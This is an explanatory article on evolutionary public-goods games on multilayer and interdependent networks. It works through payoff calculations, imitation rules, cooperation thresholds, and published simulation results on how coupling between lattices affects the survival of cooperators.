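# Public-goods games on multiplex and multilayer networks: when cooperation survives

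## What is a public-goods game on several networks?

In a public-goods game, each member of a group decides whether to pay into a common pool. The pool grows by a fixed factor, and every member then receives an equal share, including those who paid nothing. The game began in experimental economics, and *Dynamical processes and emergent behaviors in multiplex networks* (Battiston, Frasca and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the best-known game for more than two players. *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations* (Perc, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues, 2013) introduces the subject with a similar case in microbes, where some cells use their own resources to release a useful chemical and nearby cells that release none benefit just as much.

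People rarely belong to only one such group. Someone may share chores with a family, projects with colleagues and the upkeep of a website with strangers, and the money or standing they gain in one setting carries over into the others. Researchers model this by giving each setting its own network, called a layer, and letting success in one layer affect what happens in another. They then ask whether cooperation that would die out on a single network can last when people play on several. The answer depends on how the model forms groups from a network, who copies whom, and what passes between layers.

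### Payoffs in one group

Take a group of G members. A cooperator pays one unit into the pool and a defector pays nothing. If N_C members cooperate, the pool holds N_C units; the synergy factor r turns these into r·N_C units, and each member's share is r·N_C/G. The payoffs are therefore

- for a cooperator: r·N_C/G − 1
- for a defector: r·N_C/G

With G = 5 and r = 3, five cooperators earn 2 each and five defectors earn nothing. But a member who contributes one unit gets only 3/5 of it back, because the other four members receive the rest of what it produces, so contributing lowers their payoff by 0.4 whatever the others do. In general, if m of the other members cooperate, a player earns r(m + 1)/G − 1 by cooperating and r·m/G by defecting. The difference, r/G − 1, does not depend on m and is negative whenever r is below G. So for any r between 1 and G, a group of cooperators does better than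 a group of defectors, but each member does better by defecting. This depends on each contribution adding the same amount to the pool. Perc and colleagues note that if the benefit flattens off as contributions increase, some level of contribution can be stable even among purely self-interested players.

When players copy one another, their incomes relative to other players matter. In a mixed group, every defector finishes exactly one unit ahead of every cooperator, because both receive the same share but only the cooperator has paid. This is true even when r is larger than G and a player would raise its own income by contributing. In a large population whose groups form anew at random, copying successful players leads to universal defection for every r below G.

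### How a network creates groups

A network changes this because players meet the same few others repeatedly. In the usual construction, each player forms a group with all its neighbours and also joins the group that each neighbour forms, so a player with k links belongs to k + 1 groups. On a square lattice, a grid in which everyone has four neighbours, each group has five members and each player takes part in five games per round. Two players without a direct link still meet if they have a common neighbour, because both join that neighbour's group. A player on the lattice therefore shares groups with twelve others, although it has only four links.

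Most simulations add up a player's payoffs from all its groups. *Public goods games on any population structure* (Wang and Su, 2026) averages them instead. The two methods differ only by a constant factor when every player has the same number of links, but the choice can change the result on networks with a few very well-connected players.

Overlapping groups can let cooperators earn more than defectors, as happens on a lattice where a straight border separates cooperators on the left from defectors on the right. A cooperator on the border belongs to one group with five cooperators, three groups with four and one group where it is the only cooperator, which adds up to 18. With r still at 3, its shares come to 18 × 3/5 = 10.8, or 5.8 after subtracting its five contributions. The defector next to it belongs to one group with four cooperators, three groups with one and one group with none, so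 it collects 7 × 3/5 = 4.2 and contributes nothing. The two players share two groups, and the defector earns one unit more in each. The cooperator more than makes up for this in its three other groups, where most members cooperate. Researchers call it network reciprocity when cooperators survive by clustering together in this way. Real borders are ragged and change partly by chance, so cooperators on the lattice need a somewhat higher r than this calculation suggests.

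### How strategies spread

Players in these models do not work out what would be best for them. They look at a neighbour and sometimes copy it. Suppose that player i, with payoff π_i, compares itself with a randomly chosen neighbour j, with payoff π_j. Under the Fermi rule, which takes its name from a formula in physics,

probability that i copies j = 1 / (1 + exp[(π_i − π_j)/K])

If j has earned more than i, the exponent is negative and the probability is above one half; if j has earned less, it is below one half. The noise K determines how strongly the payoffs affect this probability. As K approaches zero, i copies j only when j has earned more, and as K grows very large, the probability approaches one half regardless of the payoffs. With K = 0.5, a value used in many simulations, the defector at the lattice border described above would copy the cooperator with a probability of 0.96.

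*Determinants of public cooperation in multiplex networks* (Battiston, Perc and Latora, 2017) is inconsistent about who copies whom. The rule as printed makes sense if j copies i, but the text has i do the comparing. Taken literally, that would make a worse-off player more likely to be copied than a better-off one. The paper also says that in the limit of small K, j copies i only if i has earned more, which shows that the ordinary rule was intended.

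The values of K are not always comparable either. Perc and colleagues divide the payoff difference by G as well as by K. Wang and Su write the same rule with a selection strength δ in place of 1/K and study δ close to zero, reasoning that many things besides the game influence whom people imitate. With δ = 0.01, the payoff gap of 1.6 at the lattice border would raise the probability of copying only from 0.500 to 0.504.

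### Three ways of joining layers

The vocabulary for linked networks is not quite settled. *Evolutionary games on multilayer networks* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2015) uses "multilayer network" for the whole family. In a multiplex network, the same players appear in every layer but have different links in each. In interdependent networks, the players differ from one network to the next, but how well a player does in one network depends on how well a partner does in the other. But Battiston and colleagues class a well-known model of interdependent networks as a multiplex game. In practice, the models differ in which payoffs count when one player copies another, and in how many strategies each player has.

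Models of interdependent networks match players one to one and mix their payoffs. Wang, Szolnoki and Perc (2012), in *Evolution of public cooperation on interdependent networks*, placed players on two square lattices, A and B, and paired each player x on A with the player x′ at the same position on B. Copying depends on a player's utility, αP_x + (1 − α)P_x′, where P_x and P_x′ are the payoffs x and x′ earn in their own games. Both members of a pair have the same utility. At α = 0.01, whether a neighbour copies a player on A depends almost entirely on what that player's partner earns on B, while copying on B depends almost entirely on what the players there earn themselves. Players copy only neighbours on their own lattice, because copying between lattices would in effect make them one larger network.

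That scheme treats the two networks unequally unless α is one half. A later version by the same three researchers is symmetric. Wang, Szolnoki and Perc (2013), in *Interdependent network reciprocity in evolutionary games*, gave player x the utility

U_x = (1 − α − β)P_x + α⟨P_x⟩ + β⟨P_x′⟩

Here ⟨P_x⟩ and ⟨P_x′⟩ are the average payoffs of the four neighbours of x and the four neighbours of its partner. The number β measures how strongly the networks depend on each other, and at β = 0 they are separate. Suppose that x earns 4, its neighbours earn 6 on average and its partner's neighbours earn 10 on average. With α = 0.15 and β = 0.5, values used in several of the simulations, U_x is 1.4 + 0.9 + 5 = 7.3. More than two thirds of this total comes from the partner's neighbours, with whom x never plays. The partner's own payoff affects U_x only through its effect on those neighbours.

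In the multiplex models, each person plays in every layer and may behave differently in each, for example by cooperating with friends but not with colleagues. Battiston and colleagues (2017) gave each player a separate strategy for each layer and added up the payoffs from all layers. At each step, the simulation picks one layer, one player and one of that player's neighbours in that layer. The player compares total payoffs with the neighbour but copies only the neighbour's strategy in the chosen layer. The justification is that people can often see how well someone is doing overall without seeing where the income came from. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2015), in *Cooperation in group-structured populations with two layers of interactions*, made the same two assumptions, separate strategies and summed payoffs, for populations divided into groups. Su, McAvoy and colleagues (2020), in *Evolution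 of prosocial behavior in multilayer populations*, made them for the donation game, in which a cooperator gives up some payoff to benefit one other player.

When payoffs are summed across layers, a player who cooperates in a group can earn more overall than one who defects in it. Suppose G = 5 and r = 3 again, with only one group per layer to keep the arithmetic short. In layer one, Ana and Ben are in the same group, which has three cooperators, including Ana. She earns 3 × 3/5 − 1 = 0.8, while Ben defects and earns 1.8. In layer two, Ana defects in a group with three cooperators and earns 1.8, while Ben's group has no cooperators and he earns nothing. Ana's total is 2.6 and Ben's is 1.8.

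If only layer one counted, Ben would be one unit ahead of Ana, and at K = 0.5 he would copy her cooperation with a probability of 0.12. But Ana's total payoff is 0.8 higher than Ben's, which raises the probability to 0.83. Ben may well start to cooperate in layer one because of income that Ana earned by free-riding in layer two.

The mistake can just as easily favour defection. If Ben had been the one with the profitable group in layer two, his defection in layer one would have looked even better than it was. Adding up payoffs helps cooperators in one layer only if they tend to be the players who do well in the other, or if the confusion slows defectors more than it slows cooperators.

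In the remaining case, each player uses the same strategy in every layer. Wang and colleagues, in their 2015 survey, mention a single choice that friends, colleagues and family each see in their own way. Such a player cannot be generous in one layer and selfish in another, so all of the player's income comes from the same strategy, and adding layers mainly gives the player more games.

Even so, playing on several layers differs from playing on a single network that combines all their links. Someone with four links in each of two layers, and no neighbour in common between them, plays in ten groups of five. If everyone is in that position, merging the layers would put each player in nine groups of nine, and a contributor would get back r/9 of each unit instead of r/5. Models of this kind can also separate playing from copying. In one that Battiston and colleagues describe, for games between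 pairs, players earn payoffs from neighbours in one layer and choose whom to imitate from neighbours in another.

### Edge overlap

Edge overlap, written ω, measures how similarly two layers connect the same people. It is the number of links present in both layers divided by the number present in at least one.

Suppose that Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dan form a ring in layer one, with the links Ana–Ben, Ben–Cleo, Cleo–Dan and Dan–Ana. In layer two they form a ring in a different order, with the links Ana–Ben, Ben–Dan, Dan–Cleo and Cleo–Ana. The layers share two links, Ana–Ben and Cleo–Dan, out of six different links in total, so the overlap ω is 2/6, or one third. It is less than one half, even though each layer shares half its links with the other, because the total includes the unshared links from both layers. In their 2017 simulations, Battiston and colleagues control ω by starting with two identical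 layers and rewiring a fraction f of the links in one of them, which gives ω = (1 − f)/(1 + f). Rewiring half the links gives one third, as in the example. With more than two layers, ω is the average over all pairs.

Overlap determines how similar a player's groups are across layers. In layer one Ana's own group consists of Ana, Ben and Dan; in layer two it consists of Ana, Ben and Cleo. At ω = 1 every group has the same members in both layers, so a cluster of cooperators in one layer can have an exact counterpart in the other. At ω = 0 no two players are neighbours in both layers. ω describes only links, so even in identical layers a player with separate strategies may cooperate in one and defect in the other. The two lattices that Wang, Szolnoki and Perc coupled also have identical links, so those results all come from complete overlap, which turns out to be favourable to cooperation.

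### What counts as sustained cooperation

The weakest meaning in common use is survival, which means that some cooperators remain alongside defectors once the simulation has run long enough for their share to stop drifting. The lowest synergy factor at which this happens is the survival threshold, r_c. Without mutation, players change strategy only by copying others, so a layer in which everyone cooperates or everyone defects can never change again. Chance alone will eventually bring a small population to one of these two states, so researchers use large populations and long runs. Perc and colleagues recommend lattices of 200 to 1,600 players a side, depending on the conditions, and runs of ten thousand to a million rounds, where each player has on average one chance per round to pass on its strategy.

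A stricter meaning is takeover, where defectors disappear, which usually requires a higher r than survival does. Takeover is also ambiguous when there are several layers. With two layers, for example, one can end in full cooperation and the other in full defection, which gives the same average level of cooperation, one half, as when half the players cooperate in each layer. Battiston and colleagues distinguish these cases by also measuring what they call coherence, which is 1 when every player behaves the same way in all layers and 0 when every player cooperates in half the layers and defects in the rest.

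Mathematical work mostly uses the fixation probability instead, which is the chance that a strategy takes over the whole population from a given starting configuration. If payoffs had no influence on copying, a single cooperator placed at random among N − 1 defectors would take over with probability 1/N. Wang and Su say that selection favours cooperation when the actual probability exceeds 1/N. The weak-selection threshold, r*, is the synergy factor at which this begins when payoffs affect copying only slightly. Su and colleagues apply the same test to each layer separately and allow any starting arrangement, comparing the fixation probability with what it would be from the same arrangement if payoffs had no influence on copying.

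Selection can favour cooperation in this sense even if cooperation nearly always dies out. In a population of 100, a lone cooperator would take over by chance in 1 per cent of cases. If it takes over in 1.1 per cent, selection favours cooperation, although cooperation dies out in the other 98.9 per cent. The survival threshold, by contrast, usually comes from simulations that start with half the players cooperating and in which payoffs largely decide who copies whom. Neither threshold can therefore be used in place of the other, even on the same network.

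## When does cooperation survive on a single network?

In simulations where every player has four links, and so plays in groups of five, cooperators survive once r reaches about 3.75. At that value, a contributor gets back three quarters of each unit it contributes. Adding layers helps cooperation only if it lowers this threshold, so it is the baseline for the multilayer results. The threshold depends on how clusters of cooperators resist defectors at their edges, how much chance affects copying, and what counts as success.

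### What the edge of a cluster earns

On a square lattice, a player's payoff depends on the total number of cooperators in its five groups, counted separately in each group. If this total is S_C for a cooperator and S_D for the defector next to it, the cooperator earns r·S_C/5 − 5 and the defector earns r·S_D/5. The cooperator therefore earns more when r exceeds 25/(S_C − S_D). The totals are 18 and 7 at the straight border described earlier, but other border shapes require a higher r.

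| Cooperators form | S_C | S_D | Cooperator ahead when r exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| a single player | 5 | 2 | 8.33 |
| a two-by-two block | 11 | 5 | 4.17 |
| the corner of a large cluster | 13 | 5 | 3.13 |
| a straight edge | 18 | 7 | 2.27 |

A lone cooperator is the only contributor in all five of its groups, and each neighbour belongs to two of those groups and benefits without contributing. Network reciprocity therefore can't start without clusters of cooperators.

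The same thresholds apply with the roles reversed. A single defector surrounded by cooperators earns more than its neighbours unless r exceeds 8.33, so the last defectors are hard to remove.

Simulations usually start from a random mixture, where few cooperators have many cooperating neighbors. In their 2012 paper on coupled lattices, Wang and colleagues describe how the share of cooperators drops at first, because defectors can easily exploit scattered contributors. The surviving cooperators then gather into compact clusters and begin to spread. A lattice that behaves almost as if it were isolated settles down after about a thousand rounds.

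### Thresholds for groups of five

With K = 0.5, cooperators on the square lattice survive when r/G is at least 0.745, or r about 3.73. This threshold lies between the values for a corner and for a small block, as expected for clusters with ragged edges. The lattice's regular geometry has little effect on this threshold. Battiston and colleagues found r_c = 3.75 in their 2017 simulations of 10,000 players linked at random, with four links each.

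Defectors disappeared from those networks only when r exceeded about 6. With randomly formed groups, the outcome switches from universal defection to universal cooperation at r = 5. On a network, both strategies instead persist over a wide range of r. The network helps cooperators survive below 5, but it also helps defectors survive above 5. Defectors persist there, even though each would earn more by contributing, because players only copy one another.

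Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2009), in *Topology independent impact of noise on cooperation in spatial public goods games*, tested how the threshold depends on noise by varying K on square, honeycomb and triangular lattices and on random networks with four links per player. When players met only in pairs, the effect of noise depended on the type of network. On networks with few or no triangles (three players who are all linked to one another), cooperators did best at moderate noise. On the square lattice, the threshold rose to r = G at both very low and very high noise, so the network did not help cooperators there. On the triangular lattice, the threshold fell steadily as noise decreased.

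Szolnoki and colleagues found this steady fall on every network they tried when players interacted in full groups. They attribute it to shared membership, which connects players who have no direct link and so supplies the triangles that the network lacks. Cooperation also survived at a lower r/G in groups of five than in pairs, although defectors vanished only at a slightly higher one.

Making groups much larger can both help and hurt cooperation. Perc and colleagues show that, on a lattice with groups of 301, clusters of cooperators beat defectors even at very low r. But as defectors become rare, their payoffs rise and they invade the clusters again.

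### When some players have more links

In many real networks, a few players, called hubs, have far more links than the rest. Santos, Santos and Pacheco studied the game on such networks in 2008 under two cost rules, which Perc and colleagues describe in their review. If the cost is fixed per game, a cooperator with k links contributes one unit to each of its k + 1 groups. If the cost is fixed per player, it divides one unit among them. A cooperating hub with 99 links therefore contributes 100 units in total under the first rule and 1 unit under the second.

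Unequal numbers of links helped cooperation mainly when the cost was fixed per player. Cooperators then survived from r/(⟨k⟩ + 1) = 0.3 upward, where ⟨k⟩ is the average number of links per player. This threshold is less than half the lattice value and corresponds to r = 1.5 for an average group size of five. Cooperators took over completely at some values where none would survive on a regular network, where everyone has the same number of links.

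The cost rule matters because it changes how far a cooperator falls behind. Within one group, a hub that contributes 1/100 of a unit finishes only 0.01 behind a defector, instead of 1. It also collects a share from a hundred groups, so its total is high and its many neighbours tend to copy it. Neighbours who copy a cooperating hub start contributing, which raises its income, while those who copy a defecting hub stop contributing, which lowers it. Part of the gain therefore comes from hubs contributing only one unit in total across a hundred groups, instead of one unit to each.

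Unequal numbers of links can help cooperation even when cooperators pay the full cost in every game, at least in two-player games. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation under the Distributed Prisoner's Dilemma* (Pinheiro, Santos and Pacheco, 2012) compared paying the full cost in every game with splitting one cost over all games, using networks of 1,000 players with four links on average. At full cost, defectors won on regular networks for every multiplication factor between 1 and 2, but cooperators could dominate on scale-free networks, where a few hubs hold a large part of the links. Splitting the cost raised cooperation much further on scale-free networks. It made no substantial difference on regular networks, because there it only rescales everyone's payoffs.

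Both results use payoffs summed over all of a player's games, which favours players with many games. Perc and colleagues report that hubs lose their advantage in networks where they link mainly to other hubs.

### A condition for any network

Simulations have to be repeated for each new network. Wang and Su instead calculate r* for any single network directly from its links.

Their calculation begins with copying that ignores payoffs altogether. Player i got its strategy from some neighbour, who got it from a neighbour in turn, so one can trace each strategy back along a random walk through the network. The coalescence time τ_ij is the expected time, going backwards, until the walks from i and j meet. Players whose walks meet quickly probably inherited their strategy from the same source and so tend to behave alike. The times satisfy

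τ_ij = 1 + (1/2k_i) Σ τ_jl + (1/2k_j) Σ τ_il

where k_i is the number of links of player i. The first sum runs over the neighbours l of i and the second over the neighbours of j, and τ_ii is zero. In words, one unit of time passes, and then one of the two walks, with equal chances, moves to a random neighbour.

Now let payoffs matter a little. Selection favours cooperation if, over all linked pairs of a cooperator and a defector that such copying produces, the cooperator earns more on average. The cost it pays counts against it, and this total, which Wang and Su call τ, is larger the more often neighbours differ. In its favour are its own contributions and any extra cooperators in its groups. The coalescence times also determine the size of this benefit for each unit of r, which they call Υ. Cooperation is favoured when r·Υ exceeds τ, so

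r > τ/Υ = r*

### The star, step by step

In a star network, one hub is linked to n leaves, and the leaves have no other links. Each leaf plays in two groups. Its own group contains only itself and the hub, and the hub's group contains everyone. Suppose n is very large.

Two leaves can meet only through the hub, so their coalescence time is 1 plus that of the hub and a leaf. For the hub and a leaf, the leaf's walk steps onto the hub with probability 1/2, and the two meet. Otherwise the hub's walk moves to a leaf, almost certainly a different one. The hub–leaf time is therefore 1 plus half the leaf–leaf time, which gives 3 for the hub and a leaf and 4 for two leaves. Summing the hub–leaf time over the n links, each counted in both directions, gives τ = 2n × 3 = 6n.

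Each player's payoff is the average of what it earns in its groups. Let x_H be 1 if the hub cooperates and 0 if it defects, define x_L the same way for a given leaf, and let x̄ be the share of all leaves that cooperate.

- The hub plays almost entirely in pairs with leaves and earns r(x_H + x̄)/2 − x_H.
- The leaf earns r(x_H + x_L)/2 in its own group and r·x̄ in the hub's, less its cost in each. Its average is r(x_H + x_L)/4 + r·x̄/2 − x_L.

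Subtracting the leaf's payoff from the hub's cancels x̄ and leaves (r/4 − 1)(x_H − x_L). If only one of them cooperates, it earns more than the other exactly when r is above 4. The benefit per unit of r is a quarter of the cost, so Υ = 6n/4 and τ/Υ = 4. The critical r is somewhat higher for small stars. With nine leaves, Wang and Su's exact formula gives 4.64.

The result is less favorable to cooperation than it looks. A cooperating leaf contributes two units and gets back r/2 from its own group and almost nothing from the hub's, so it breaks even at r = 4.

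Wang and Su reach the same value with a shorter argument under the death-birth rule, where a random player dies and its neighbours compete to fill the place, with higher-earning neighbours more likely to win. The hub's strategy always replaces a dead leaf's, so leaves compete only to fill the hub's place. All leaves receive the same share from the hub's group and the same benefit from the hub's contribution to their own groups. A cooperating leaf therefore earns r/2 − 2 more than a defecting one, which is positive when r is above 4, for any number of leaves.

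Adding payoffs instead of averaging them lowers r* for a large star to 3/2 under the Fermi rule, because the hub then earns far more than any leaf. Under the death-birth rule, r* stays at 4.

### How networks compare

The table gives Wang and Su's thresholds for very large networks with averaged payoffs. Joined stars are stars whose hubs are all linked to one another. A ceiling fan is a star whose leaves are also linked in pairs, so that each pair forms a triangle with the hub.

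| Network | r*, Fermi rule | r*, death-birth rule |
|---|---|---|
| Square lattice, groups of 5 | 5 | 3.57 |
| Square lattice, groups of 9 | 9 | 5.79 |
| Star | 4 | 4 |
| Two joined stars | 2.67 | 1.82 |
| Many joined stars | 2 | 1.33 |
| Ceiling fan | 5.25 | 3.38 |

Under the Fermi rule, r* on any large regular network equals G, the point at which a contributor gets back exactly what it contributes. On joined stars, selection favours cooperation even at r = 2.67, where a leaf gets back only 1.33 of the 2 units it contributes.

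Triangles help cooperation more under the death-birth rule because players two steps apart compete with each other and also share groups. In networks of 100 players, Wang and Su found that adding links to random graphs raised r*. In small-world networks, which combine tight local circles with a few long-range links, more triangles lowered r*, though noticeably only under the death-birth rule. In scale-free networks, a little inequality helped slightly, but a lot did harm. Among sample networks with about four links per player, the small-world network did best and the scale-free one worst. Santos, Santos and Pacheco found otherwise, but they added up payoffs, let payoffs strongly influence copying, and saw the large gain when each cooperator paid a single cost.

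Wang and Su also calculated r* for all 12,111 connected networks of three to eight players. Under the Fermi rule, 98.6 per cent had a threshold of at most 30, and only fully connected networks ruled out cooperation. Under the same rule, no network supported cooperation in the donation game, where a cooperator gets nothing back from its own gift. But 30 is a lenient limit, because groups have at most eight players and contributing raises a player's own payoff once r passes 8.

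Their results on four real networks support the same conclusion. For 16 tribes in New Guinea, with 7.25 links each on average, r* is 13 or higher, and its exact value depends on the copying rule and on whether payoffs are added or averaged. A contributor to a group of average size would then get back more than one and a half times what it put in. Wang and Su conclude that network structure alone cannot fully explain cooperation in such populations.

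### Why r_c and r* are not comparable

On the square lattice with the same copying rule, r_c is 3.73 and r* is 5. The two thresholds measure different things and apply at very different noise levels. At K = 0.5, clusters with smooth edges can persist and grow. Wang and Su's simulations use selection strengths as low as δ = 0.01 on averaged payoffs, which for groups of five corresponds to K = 500 on summed payoffs, where clusters form and dissolve mostly by chance. In the pair games of Szolnoki and colleagues, the range of r where both strategies coexist narrows toward r = G as noise grows. This is also the weak-selection value for large regular networks, so the two thresholds can meet.

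The direction of an effect can differ between weak and strong selection. Wang and Szolnoki (2023) proved in *Inertia in spatial public goods games under weak selection* that reluctance to change strategy raises r* on lattices. Earlier simulations with strong selection had found that a suitable amount of reluctance promotes cooperation.

Comparing one network's r* with another's r_c can also rank the networks wrongly. The star's r* of 4 looks worse than the lattice's r_c of 3.73, but the lattice's r* under the Fermi rule is 5, so the star does better when r* is used for both under that rule. A simulation of several layers should therefore be compared with a single-layer r_c at the same noise, and a weak-selection proof with a single-layer r* under the same copying rule.

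## What happens when success on one network depends on payoffs from another?

On an isolated lattice, players are more likely to copy a neighbour who earns more. When two lattices are coupled, the neighbour's own earnings matter less, because copying also depends on the payoff of the neighbour's partner on the other lattice. In the basic models, the lattices affect each other only through payoffs. Both host the same public-goods game, unlike models in which one layer supervises another, and players do not add up payoffs from several layers as they do in the multiplex models. Depending on whose payoffs count, this coupling can more than halve the threshold for cooperation to survive or have almost no effect.

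### When one lattice follows the other

The most lopsided case comes from the 2012 model of Wang and colleagues, in which matched players on lattices A and B share one utility and α is the weight of the payoff on A. With α = 0.01, the payoff on B makes up 99 per cent of the weighting. At r/G = 0.76, just above the threshold for cooperators to survive on a single lattice, B behaved almost as if it were isolated. Defectors held most of it, and a small share of cooperators survived in compact clusters. On A, where a player's own payoff hardly mattered, cooperators replaced all the defectors.

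The takeover was slow, and A needed about 10,000 rounds to settle, ten times as many as B needed. Wang and colleagues think this slowness is what helped the cooperators. At r = 3.8, a lone cooperator earns −1.2 and the defector next to it earns 1.52. On an isolated lattice with K = 0.5, the cooperator would copy the defector with a probability of 0.996. On A, only a hundredth of this payoff gap counts, so the probability is 0.514 if the two players' partners earn the same.

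Early on, defectors lose more from this than cooperators do. Defectors spread by exploiting scattered cooperators, but a defector on A gains little utility from its cooperating neighbours, and its partner on B may have no cooperating neighbours. Cooperators are slow to spread anyway, because they must first gather into clusters. The share of cooperators reached its minimum about ten times later on A than on B, and the minimum was much higher, so more cooperators remained when the clusters began to grow.

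Slow copying on A is probably not the whole explanation. Giving a player's own payoff little weight resembles raising the noise K, and in group games on a single lattice, more noise raises the survival threshold. The link to B may therefore help in some other way. One hint is that, in the same simulation, cooperators on B whose partners defected became rarer, while pairs of cooperating partners spread. A run that slowed copying on A without linking it to B would separate the two effects.

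The bias increases the number of cooperators but does not lower the synergy factor r they need to survive. As α approaches zero, the r at which defectors vanish from A falls toward the threshold for cooperators to survive on a single lattice, so A switches almost directly from full defection to full cooperation. At exactly α = 0, a player's strategy on A no longer affects its utility, and strategies there change at random.

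Averaged over both lattices, cooperation exceeded the single-lattice level wherever the two strategies could coexist, so A's gain does not simply come at B's expense. But once everyone on A cooperates, every player on B receives the same addition to its utility. These additions cancel when two players on B compare utilities, so B again behaves like an isolated lattice.

The difference between the lattices shrinks at α = 0.4 and nearly disappears at 0.49. At α = 0.5, when both partners' payoffs count equally, each lattice behaves almost exactly like an isolated one. The payoffs at a straight border between cooperators and defectors suggest why. A cooperator at the border on A earns 2.2r − 5 more than the defector beside it. If their partners are at an identical border on B, the average gap is also 2.2r − 5. If their partners are defectors among defectors, both partners earn nothing and the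 average gap is half the gap on A. In both cases, the cooperator comes out ahead only when r exceeds 2.27, as it would on an isolated lattice.

In their 2015 survey, Wang and colleagues describe a related model by Jin and co-workers in which both lattices follow the same rule. Cooperation rises equally on both as the coupling grows stronger, but past a critical strength the lattices settle at different levels despite the shared rule.

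### When neighbours' payoffs count

The threshold for cooperation falls when a player's utility includes the payoffs of the players around it. In the 2013 model of Wang and colleagues, α is the weight on the average payoff of the player's neighbours, β is the weight on the average payoff of its partner's neighbours, and the remaining weight is on the player's own payoff. When α and β are zero, cooperators survive from r/G = 0.748 and take over at 1.09. When both are 0.45, cooperators survive from 0.33 and take over at 0.35. In groups of five, this lowers the survival threshold from r = 3.74 to r = 1.65, at which a contributor gets back only a third of each unit it contributes.

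Wang and colleagues caution that this comparison does not isolate the effect of coupling. Raising α and β together gives neighbours more influence and also makes the lattices more dependent on each other. When both are 0.45, a player's own payoff has a tenth of the weight.

At the straight border, three of the cooperator's four neighbours cooperate, but only one of the defector's four does. If players compared only their neighbours' average payoffs, the cooperator would be ahead by 1.7r − 2.5 instead of 2.2r − 5. The cost disadvantage halves because one of the defector's neighbours also pays and one of the cooperator's does not, while the benefit shrinks by less than a quarter. The cooperator would therefore get ahead once r exceeds 1.47.

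The table combines the two gaps using weights from the simulations. At a matched border, the partners are at an identical border on the other lattice. At an unmatched border, the partners are surrounded only by defectors, so the other lattice adds nothing to either side.

| Weights | Border | Cooperator's lead at r = 3.5 | Cooperator ahead when r exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = β = 0 | either | 2.70 | 2.27 |
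| α = 0.15, β = 0.5 | matched | 3.19 | 1.80 |
| α = 0.15, β = 0.5 | unmatched | 1.46 | 2.07 |
| α = β = 0.45 | matched | 3.38 | 1.57 |

The last value, 1.57, is close to the simulated threshold of 1.65. But at a matched border, neighbours earn the same on both lattices, so it doesn't matter whether the weight is on α or β. A single lattice with α = 0.9 and no coupling would also give 1.57. The large fall in the threshold may therefore result more from averaging over neighbours than from having two lattices.

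When the weights were changed one at a time in the simulations, raising α increased cooperation at every value of β. Raising β generally increased it too, but only slightly when α was low, and the effect of β depended more on α as r fell. Coupling helps only if cooperators can already form clusters on each lattice.

### Why clusters have to match

Compared with a cluster on an isolated lattice, at α = 0.15 and β = 0.5 an unmatched cluster has only about half the lead at its border, while a matched cluster has a larger lead. Coupling should therefore favour cooperators who cluster in the same places on both lattices and harm those who do not. Wang and colleagues tested this in several ways with the same weights.

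At r/G = 0.7, the researchers first counted pairs of neighbouring cooperators. The pairs became rarer and then more common at the same times on both lattices, although no strategy passed between them. The researchers then kept shuffling the strategies on one lattice so that clusters could not form there. Cooperators died out on both lattices, even though only one was shuffled. Without shuffling, cooperators spread widely.

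This test shows that the gain from coupling depends on clusters forming on both lattices. The border calculation suggests that a disturbed partner is worse than none, since half of each player's utility is then unrelated to what happens around that player. The test does not show this, because at r/G = 0.7 cooperators would die out on an ordinary isolated lattice too.

Another run, at r/G = 0.66, started with one round cluster of cooperators in the same place on both lattices, two others that each existed on only one lattice, and some cooperators scattered at random. The unmatched clusters and the scattered cooperators died out early, while the matched cluster eventually spread across both lattices. Wang and colleagues call this extra support for matching clusters interdependent network reciprocity.

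The effect also appeared with three lattices, each giving weight β to each of the other two. At r/G = 0.7, raising β became very effective only once α exceeded about 0.17. All of these runs used identical square lattices, and Wang and colleagues leave open how much the networks can differ before the effect disappears.

### How much coupling is best?

In the symmetric model, cooperation generally increased with coupling. In several other models, cooperation peaks at an intermediate level of coupling, but they define coupling differently, and some of the most detailed evidence comes from two-player games.

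Cooperation in a public-goods game can be most widespread when only some players have links to a second network. In *Probabilistic interconnection between interdependent networks promotes cooperation in the public goods game*, Wang, Chen and Wang (2012) linked each player to its counterpart on a second lattice with probability p. A linked player also joined the game centred on its counterpart and could copy the counterpart's strategy. They measured the return per unit contributed as η, which is r divided by the average group size, 5 + p. The lowest η at which everyone cooperated was 1.04 without links, 0.92 at p = 0.5 and 0.98 at p = 0.9. At η = 0.9, about 72 per cent of players cooperated without links, 97 per cent at p = 0.5 and 77 per cent when everyone had a link.

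The advantage looks smaller in terms of r, because groups grow as p rises. Full cooperation requires an r of 5.2 without links, 5.06 at p = 0.5 and 5.78 at p = 0.9.

Cooperation also spread to a lattice that started with no cooperators, even when p was very small. That can happen only because players copy strategies across lattices. The optimum therefore describes how many links to place between two halves of one larger network, and it need not hold when only payoffs link the lattices.

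Wang, Szolnoki and Perc (2013), in *Optimal interdependence between networks for the evolution of cooperation*, let players copy only others on their own lattice, but used two-player games rather than public-goods games. Most of their runs used the prisoner's dilemma, in which two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector earns b from a cooperator, and all other payoffs are zero. A random fraction ρ of players on each lattice had a link to a counterpart on the other lattice, which added α times the counterpart's payoff to their own. Cooperation was most common when about half the players had links, if α was large. The result held for three copying rules, on a triangular lattice, and in the snowdrift game, a milder dilemma in which cooperating is the better reply to a defector.

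Linking half the players to the other network supports cooperation better than linking all of them, because it creates inequality between players. A linked player tends to have a higher utility than its unlinked neighbours, so they copy its strategy. As with hubs on a single network, this favours cooperators, because they gain when their neighbours copy them, while defectors lose.

To test this explanation, the researchers made players with a link to the other lattice one-twentieth as likely to be copied as normal. The benefit of coupling disappeared. When they instead made players without links less likely to be copied, the benefit grew. They also tried coupling in one direction, so that only players on one lattice gained from the other. Cooperators then survived up to the same b as on an isolated lattice.

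At high b, cooperators also died out if ρ, the density of players with links, was below a minimum, however strong the links were. The lowest minimum was about 0.19, roughly the density below which the areas influenced by these players no longer connect. Clusters on the two lattices did not have to occupy matching positions, unlike in the symmetric public-goods model.

### Links that players earn

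In these models, the researchers decide how many players are linked to their counterparts. Wang, Szolnoki and Perc (2014), in *Self-organization towards optimally interdependent networks by means of coevolution*, let this number emerge from the game, again a prisoner's dilemma. A player's influence, or how readily others copied it, rose each time a neighbour copied its strategy and fell each time it failed to pass its strategy on. Players were linked to their counterparts only while their influence was above a set level.

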